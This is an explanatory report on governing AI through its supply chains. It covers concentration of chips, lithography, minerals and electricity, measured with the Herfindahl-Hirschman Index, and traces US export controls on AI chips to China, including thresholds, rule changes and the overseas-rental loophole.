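# Governing AI through its supply chains: chips, minerals, electricity and China

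## What it means to govern AI through its supply chain

Governing AI through its supply chain means controlling the physical inputs to AI, such as chips, chipmaking machines, minerals and electricity, to influence who can build it and on what terms. The main targets are frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, because training them takes very large amounts of compute, or processing capacity. The approach has precedents outside AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons, and governments restrict the sale of nuclear material.

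### From the mine to the model

The chain begins with mines and refineries, which supply the metals used in chips, magnets, batteries and power equipment. For several of these metals, most of the refining happens in China. Chipmaking machines come next. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML builds all of them. Chip factories use these machines to make AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and sits beside the processor, feeds it data quickly.

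Data-centre operators install these chips by the thousand, with networking and cooling, and connect the buildings to a power supply. Every earlier step uses electricity too, but the new demand that worries governments comes from the data centres. The chain ends with the trained model, a file of numbers called weights that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than training required.

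Watts measure how fast a machine uses electricity, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt machine uses in an hour. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (100 million watts) for 24 hours uses 2,400 megawatt-hours.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the scale with a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of those chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 servers draw about 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. That was a large cluster at the time, but developers of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates now plan in gigawatts, or thousands of megawatts.

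### Rules for developers, or control of what they need

Like most regulation, direct rules on AI place duties on whoever makes or sells the product. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A company with enough chips may still train as large a model as it likes, provided that it meets these duties.

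Controls on inputs apply earlier in the chain. A government can refuse a licence to export chips without knowing what model the buyer has in mind, and it needs legal authority over the seller but not the buyer.

A single policy can regulate both AI developers and computing hardware. According to Sastry and colleagues, US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and share the results of safety tests, and required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

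### Trade as a source of power

The thinking behind input controls is much older than AI. In 1945 the economist Albert O. Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how states use commerce for political ends. Its central idea is the influence effect, which Eichengreen (2026) sums up as a dominant state arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Suppose that trade between two countries is 2% of the larger one's total and 40% of the smaller one's. Either could stop the trade, but the larger one's threat to do so is far more credible. Hirschman also measured how far large traders favoured small partners and how far countries depended on a few markets. The second measure is an ancestor of the concentration index that competition authorities use today. Few people read the book when it came out, but it is now a founding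 text of geoeconomics, the study of economic means to geopolitical ends.

Hirschman's account concerns pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) apply the argument to networks. They argue that globalisation spread economic power unevenly because each new participant in a network gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. Banks, for example, send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that opened in 1973. Some 500 firms in 22 countries used it when it sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank shut out of SWIFT can hardly do business abroad, although nobody designed the system as a weapon.

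A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer sees everyone. They call either use weaponised interdependence. To do either, the state needs laws and agencies that can compel the firms at the hub. The United States had both for finance. On the internet, it could collect data from American companies but had no institutions to make them cut off other countries, so it had only the panopticon effect.

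Both effects have counterparts in AI. Refusing to license chips uses the chokepoint, while requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers is closer to the panopticon. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a requirement as a way to make AI development visible to governments. The United States is not the only state that can use its position in this way. After Washington announced a framework deal with China in June 2025, Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* that Americans were finding out how it feels to have this kind of power used against them.

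### Why compute, and whether electricity is like it

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through compute rather than its other ingredients. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster fills an industrial building and uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few suppliers make it, and at several steps there are only one or two. Sastry and colleagues also scored the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on these properties. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is clear enough.

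| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The comparison includes electricity only as one of the signs that reveal a data centre. Electricity does well on two of the four properties. A load of 100 megawatts is hard to hide, although an operator might conceal it inside another industrial site or underground. Electricity is also easier to measure than compute, because meters already record it. A meter reading doesn't show what the computers were doing, but neither does a count of chips.

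Electricity is excludable only at home, where a utility can refuse to connect a data centre to its grid or a government can order it to refuse. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling a chip in Shanghai, but it cannot switch off a power station there. Some electricity does cross borders, and Fishman (2026) notes in *How to Fight an Economic War* that American grids rely partly on Canadian supply. But this trade between neighbours gives neither country control over the world market.

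Electricity does not meet the condition of concentrated supply. Countries make it from coal, gas, water, wind, sunlight and uranium, and no single firm or state controls most buyers' access to all of these. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about oil, whose market has too many sellers to offer a single point of control. The comparison is not exact, because electricity needs a network and oil can travel by ship. But the hubs of a power grid mostly lie inside one country, and the government that could restrict power through them usually wants the data centres.

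So if one state can use energy against another's AI industry, its leverage probably comes from fuel or equipment rather than electricity itself. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and Fishman describes how Iran disrupted that traffic in 2026 by striking a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Countries that burn imported gas for power have reason to worry about such disruptions. The equipment that generates and carries electricity could also be a source of leverage, depending on who makes it.

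### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

A chokepoint is an input that one firm or state controls and can withhold, and that buyers cannot quickly replace. One example is ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think a factory could make high-end chips without them, but the process would be much less efficient.

Fishman sets three tests for a chokepoint: one country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and cutting them off must hurt them far more than it hurts the seller. A large market share is therefore not enough. Medical masks, for example, met only some of these tests. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports the shelves emptied. But within a year American factories had quadrupled their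 output of N95 masks, so China could not have kept its advantage.

A bottleneck is an input whose short supply limits output, whether or not anyone could withhold it on purpose. Grid connections in the United States are an example. A developer with the money, land and chips for a data centre may still have to wait for permits and power lines, even when no foreign government is restricting supply.

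The same good can be a bottleneck for one buyer and a chokepoint for another at the same time. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders of chips. Chips were a bottleneck for an American company facing that wait, and a chokepoint for a Chinese company that Washington had barred from buying the same chips.

Not everyone distinguishes between these terms. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, uses "chokepoint" for any key technology or supply-chain node that can be "disrupted or exploited", which includes accidents as well as threats. That definition suits a government planning for every kind of interruption, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about electricity. A country facing a chokepoint in the narrower sense looks for other suppliers,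 builds stockpiles or bargains with whoever controls the supply, whereas a country short of grid connections has to build lines and approve them faster.

### Three aims that officials mix

Governments control AI inputs to keep them from a rival, to attach conditions to access and to secure their own supply. Officials often talk as if these aims were one policy.

Denial is the simplest aim. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said American chip controls were meant to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and AI. Controls with this aim can succeed without changing Chinese policy, as long as they slow Chinese development.

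A government that attaches conditions to a sale wants the buyer to have the goods, but only on those conditions. In the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI conglomerate aligned with the Emirati state, the Emirates own the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft runs it and handles compliance under an agreement between the US and Emirati governments. Such conditions are binding only as long as the buyer needs the seller.

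Denying China technology and supplying it on conditions can require opposite policies. Fishman uses the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To deter an invasion, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve, but to weaken China's forces beforehand, it should cut off the technology now. Within the Trump administration, Secretary of State Marco Rubio has favored tighter chip controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored getting China "addicted" to American chips. Either position is coherent, but alternating between them gives China time to find other suppliers without denying it much technology.

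Securing supply means reducing a country's own exposure. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* singles out as revealing a June 2025 speech in which Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. The American response has included equity stakes in mining companies and pressure on TSMC to build a factory in Arizona. Building power stations also counts as securing supply, since it adds to a country's own capacity without reducing a rival's.

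A state that is denied supplies also tends to look for secure sources. Farrell and Newman observed that when the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing seems to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips.

### Managed interdependence

In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that owning the whole supply chain to avoid dependence is structurally infeasible for "almost any country". They rate China a leader in every layer of the chain and the United States in every layer except physical inputs, but even these two countries are not self-sufficient. China's strength in chip manufacturing is in older generations of chips, and the United States imports nearly all of its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan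 for advanced chips.

They recommend managed interdependence. A government should work out where it depends on others at each layer of the supply chain, act where it can make a difference, buy from more suppliers and partners, and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them. Sim and colleagues reach a similar view for middle powers and put more emphasis on the need to choose. They argue that Britain cannot build a rival to the American cloud companies and should spend its money elsewhere. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, which all benefit from open markets, but it says that donations do not influence its findings. The case against self-sufficiency does not depend on trusting Brookings, though, because the costs of copying ASML or TSMC are clear from the two companies' histories.

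Energy fits this advice less well than minerals or chips do. Tanner and colleagues count it among the chain's "choke points", but the problems they list for established markets are permitting delays, congested grids and local opposition. Their remedies for minerals include buying from allies and building stockpiles. For energy, they propose expanding grids, using a wider mix of sources, putting data centres next to power plants and signing long-term power contracts. A country can do nearly all of this at home. Trade policy can still make the shortage worse. They write that the 10% US tariff on Canadian energy has contributed to a significant fall in Canada's electricity exports to the United States.

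## Where the inputs to AI are concentrated

Advice to buy from more suppliers helps only where more suppliers exist. Evidence on where they exist is scattered because chip analysts, geologists and energy agencies each measure their own industry in their own units. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration across most of the supply chain on a single scale, with figures as of July 2026. The market for AI models, where competition authorities have mostly focused, is among the least concentrated in the chain, while the market for the metal gallium is among the most concentrated.

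### One scale for the whole chain

The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which goes back to Hirschman's 1945 work on trade. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each market share gives large suppliers extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a market split evenly among a hundred suppliers scores 100. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800.

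Take high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the world's entire supply. Akimitsu gives the largest share as about 57% and the index as 4,174, which implies about 22% and 21% for the other two:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For memory that number is about 2.4, so the market is more concentrated than it would be if its three suppliers were the same size.

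The scores below come from the same calculation. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. Rare earths are used in strong magnets, including those in some wind turbines, and graphite is used in batteries.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
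| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source names, so each index is a minimum. Leaving out the other suppliers makes little difference to the highest scores. The packaging score is TSMC's 90% squared, or 8,100, and it would rise only to 8,200 if one other company held the remaining 10%. But this method also means that the scores for packaging, rare earths and graphite contain no more information than the leading share.

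It is safer to say that the chain has several very concentrated steps, most of them well before the model, than to describe a gradient, as Akimitsu does, with concentration rising from the finished model back towards the mine. Copper mining is as far from the finished model as any step, but it scores 1,206, about the same as model use. Lithography is in the middle of the chain and has the highest possible score.

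Some chipmaking steps have no index because only the largest shares are available. Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors, five companies make 90% of silicon wafers, and one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. Many of the chip figures are market analysts' estimates, which change from quarter to quarter, so it helps to compare them with other counts. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), similarly reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but it puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60%, well below 86%. The difference probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. These chips supply much of the remaining compute, but a count of accelerator sales can easily miss them.

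China and the United States both depend on Taiwan for chips, but a supplier's large share does not show which customer would suffer most if the supply stopped. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, includes a model that follows chips through each country's industries. The model estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

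### Many companies, two countries

Model use has the lowest score in the table and the weakest evidence. Akimitsu took the shares from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and every other provider had less than 16%. These figures exclude people who open a chatbot directly and businesses that buy from the model's developer.

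An index calculated from revenue would probably be well above 1,150. Chinese models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic that month, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. A cheap model can attract many requests and still bring in little money.

Grouping the developers by country raises the index far more. Suppose ten companies each have 10% of a market, which gives an index by company of 1,000. If five of them are American and five Chinese, the index by country is 50² + 50² = 5,000, although no company's market share has changed.

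Frontier models are much more concentrated by country than by developer. In Akimitsu's sample, which comes from Epoch's database, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025, American organisations 68, and organisations elsewhere 17. The Chinese and American shares alone give a country concentration index of about 4,040, while the index by developer was around 490. Akimitsu reports that the country index rose further to 5,539 in 2026, but that figure rests on only 23 models released by July. Which country leads depends on which models are counted. Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 puts the United States ahead, with 50 models to China's 30.

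The distinction between companies and states matters because different kinds of policy affect each. A competition authority can block a merger between two domestic cloud companies, but it cannot create a competitor to ASML or break up another country's refineries. Akimitsu concludes that governments can change the most concentrated layers only through export controls and industrial policy (public support for chosen industries).

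A country's share of the AI supply chain depends on how one assigns companies to countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates where companies are headquartered from where production happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

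### Losing a cheap input

A dominant supplier can raise its price or refuse to sell. The harm from a higher price depends on how much of the finished product's cost the input makes up. Let p be the input's price, x the amount that goes into one unit of the product, and C the total cost of that unit. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = p × x / C

If the price rises by a fraction g and the maker uses as much of the input as before, the cost goes up by g × p × x. As a fraction of the total cost, that is g × θ. So a 50% price rise in an input that makes up 20% of the cost raises the cost by 10%. A maker who can manage with less of the input will pay less than that, but for small price changes the saving is negligible. Economists therefore write the result as

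∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

which means that a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent.

For inputs like gallium, the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. Akimitsu calls gallium's share of a chip's cost negligible but doesn't give a number. If the share were 0.1%, a tenfold rise in the price of gallium would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9%, which a chipmaker would hardly notice. But if no gallium were for sale, a factory making chips that require it would have to stop production.

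A partial cut-off of gallium should hurt chipmakers less than its size suggests, because they can outbid most other users. To cut chipmakers off completely, a supplier has to remove nearly all gallium from the market and prevent resale, which is much easier with 99% of production than with 60%. Stockpiling is also attractive because the stock costs little compared with the output it protects. World production of primary gallium in 2025 was only about 909 tonnes.

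Electricity is a partial exception. It is the largest single expense in running a model, so a higher price does affect the operator. But Akimitsu points out that it is a small part of a data centre's cost once the hardware is included. Epoch estimates that servers alone account for 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt site. A company that has already paid for the chips loses more by leaving them idle than by buying expensive power, so the greater worry with electricity, as with gallium, is being unable to get it.

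### From the ore to the refinery

If most of a mineral lay under one country, other governments could do little except look for substitutes and build stockpiles. To check whether minerals are this concentrated, Akimitsu calculated the index for reserves as well as for mining and refining. Reserves are the part of a mineral that miners could extract profitably with today's prices and technology.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
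|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | no figure |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises from left to right in every row. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. It has 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either.

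Gallium has no reserve figure because it has no ore of its own. It occurs in traces in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refineries can recover it while they turn bauxite into alumina. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce it but stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium came onto the market. Akimitsu cites a 2016 assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production. This would require new recovery equipment at existing plants but no new mines.

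Much of the concentration came from decisions about where to build refineries, so other countries could in principle build their own. Private companies have mostly not done so. An established refiner can cut its price until a newcomer fails, and it has years of experience that the newcomer lacks. Akimitsu proposes a guaranteed buyer or a minimum price, which would let investors finance a refinery without fearing a price war. Since China began licensing gallium exports in 2023, companies have announced projects to recover the metal in six countries, including Australia, Canada and the United States.

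Even where ore is dispersed, rebuilding is slow. A new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and Akimitsu expects refineries to take longer. Some buyers can switch materials in the meantime. Batteries without cobalt, for example, grew from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. Buyers of rare earths have no comparable alternative, because the usual magnet without them has about a tenth of the strength and recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets. Cobalt is the one mineral whose ore Akimitsu considers truly concentrated, with half of the reserves in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

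The mineral figures have firmer support than most of the chip figures. The production and reserve figures come from the US Geological Survey, and the processing shares come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and industry bodies. China accounts for about 70% of rare-earth mining and roughly 90% of refining, according to 2026 publications from the Survey and the IEA, which Akimitsu also cites.

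Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, describes a separate study which found that China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. This figure is very unlikely to refer to ore, since China has 52% of the reserves, so at best it supports the figure for China's share of processing. The study also found that just over 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China. A buyer who looked only at that total could easily overlook the dependence on rare earths.

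Akimitsu's single-author paper is the only source for the combined scale, but its data and code are public, and other organisations collected nearly all of the underlying shares. A reader who distrusts the index can use those shares instead, and the ranking would barely change, except for model use, where the result depends on which data are used.

### Why electricity has no score

Akimitsu does not give electricity an index because no seller's market share explains the shortage. New American power plants typically wait about five years for a grid connection, whoever owns them.

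An index would also depend almost entirely on how one defined the market. A data centre that can buy only from its local utility faces a monopoly, which scores 10,000, while a market that included every power company in the United States would score very low. Neither score would show how much leverage a foreign government has.

Any such leverage would come from the fuel and equipment that power stations need. Nuclear plants use enriched uranium, solar panels contain refined silicon, some wind turbines use rare-earth magnets, and grid batteries need graphite and lithium. Akimitsu argues that moving from fossil fuels to renewables therefore shifts the dependence to refined minerals, which come from fewer countries.

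Dependence on imported fuel takes effect faster than dependence on imported materials. A gas-fired power station needs fuel every day, while a solar farm needs silicon only when it is built, so a halt in silicon exports affects only new solar farms. A state that withholds minerals can therefore slow the growth of another country's power supply, but it cannot shut down the plants already running.

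Electricity also helps explain who refines the minerals. Silicon comes from quartz, which is abundant almost everywhere, but smelting it takes a lot of power. Western smelters closed when their electricity became expensive, and China now makes 87% of the world's silicon metal. Manufacturers can avoid mined graphite by making a synthetic kind from petroleum coke, but this also needs cheap power, and China's share of the battery-grade product is 91 to 94%. A country with cheap power can therefore make materials that a distant rival needs and withhold them, even though it cannot withhold the electricity itself.

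### Where the chips end up

Epoch AI has the best current estimate of how AI compute is divided between countries, based on customs records and figures for China's own production. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American and Chinese shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 5,280, so compute is about as concentrated by country as AI models are.

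Customs records work for this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's findings, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. The report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so its details deserve some caution. It also says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing performance, because China relies more on weaker chips. Comparisons of national shares therefore need to specify which measure they use.

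These shares could change quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 60% of all AI compute ever installed is less than a year old. If a country lost access to new chips, its share would shrink within a year or two, even if every chip it owned kept working.

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. This older estimate is a poor guide to the trend and doesn't show that China's share has since fallen by a third, because the dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) also treated the Chinese numbers in Epoch's data as lower bounds, since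 little reliable information is available about China's computing infrastructure.

Counts of the largest sites are similarly incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that only three of some 60 giant AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 are in China. But these sites represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China may have more of its chips in smaller buildings, or in large ones that outsiders have not identified.

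Using records of chip purchases, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Akimitsu's cloud score of 1,410 is a limited guide to this concentration because it uses revenue from all cloud services, not only AI, and treats the companies as separate. All five are American, so a concentration index of ownership by country would be at least 5,041.

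China's share is the less certain of the two, partly because some of its chips arrive illegally. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined performance of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. This estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Renting gives Chinese companies access to more compute than the 10% inside China, but customs records don't show how much more.

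## US export controls on AI chips and overseas data centres

Until November 2026, American export law largely did not cover Chinese companies renting AI chips abroad, although the United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China for four years. A Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could still train a model on one in Malaysia or Singapore, as long as someone else owned it. Chips rented abroad do not appear in China's customs records.

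The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls, and its authority extends to factories outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, certain goods made abroad fall under American export law if their makers used American technology, software or machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Washington can therefore require a licence for shipments to China of chips made in Taiwan or memory made in South Korea.

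### A score for each chip

The first broad controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which calculate as fast as the originals but exchange data more slowly. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test and relying on two measures of processing power.

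The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

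The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length, b, is half as large, so the score is the same. A chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600. Without this test, a buyer could assemble a powerful system from many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800.

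| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. A lighter set of controls in that rule starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just below both limits. But neither measure includes memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. A chip running a large model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 is far better at this work than its TPP alone would lead one to expect.

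The 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking tools. Suppliers needed a licence to send equipment to Chinese factories making processors at 16 nanometres or below, or advanced memory chips. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories. The Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the other important toolmakers, adopted their own controls in 2023. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, therefore makes its most advanced processors on an older type of machine, which has to print some layers several times. This takes longer and produces more defective chips.

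### Memory and contract factories

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls. The main makers of this memory are South Korean or American. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can have SMIC manufacture its processors, but the processors also need this memory. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory before the rule, which was bound to delay the rule's effect.

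Huawei had also obtained processors from TSMC through intermediaries. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend 910B this way. Each Ascend 910C combines two of these pieces, so Huawei had enough for about a million 910Cs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January. A factory making an advanced processor for an outside designer must now presume that the chip needs a licence. The factory can overcome that presumption if the US government has approved the designer, or if a trusted factory or packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator.

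### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

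*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule allowed nearly free trade with 18 allies and partners. The rule also let approved companies build data centres abroad under a general authorisation. Most other countries faced a national cap of about 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. Under an exception for small buyers, each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

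The caps would have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of compute in countries such as Malaysia. They would also have restricted buyers with no connection to China, and chip companies and foreign governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. The bureau also warned companies that day that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American law, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

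The abandoned rule took 18 months to replace. During that time the older controls on China still applied, but it was unclear which parts of the abandoned rule remained in force.

### Two reversals on sales to China

The US government also reversed its policy on which chips Chinese companies could buy directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold H20s and materials. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue. But by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

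The H200 was a larger concession. It has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. Until January 2026, officials refused licences for such chips by default. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change to case-by-case review, which came with a US tariff on chips in the same performance range. The government uses the tariff to collect its share of the sale, which *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless, 2026) puts at 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import duty on chips made in Taiwan if they enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

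The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions on chip exports to China. China may receive no more than half the volume of a given chip that American customers receive, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must check the buyer. Applicants must also list the chips' remote users, so officials would learn who was using compute inside China.

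This policy allowed chip sales to China under certain conditions, so it depended on China wanting the chips enough to accept those conditions. In late February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and didn't know whether Beijing would allow imports.

### Why Chinese companies could train abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in an overseas data centre and train a model on them without bringing any chips into China. It uploads code and data, runs the training and downloads the finished weights. American export law was written for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, and computing time is none of these.

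The bureau had confirmed this reading long before it controlled AI chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the reading dates to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. The bureau reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Chinese companies made use of this reading. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia.

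Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. After the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, many companies wondered whether this requirement still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did. The bureau added that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop their existing business (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

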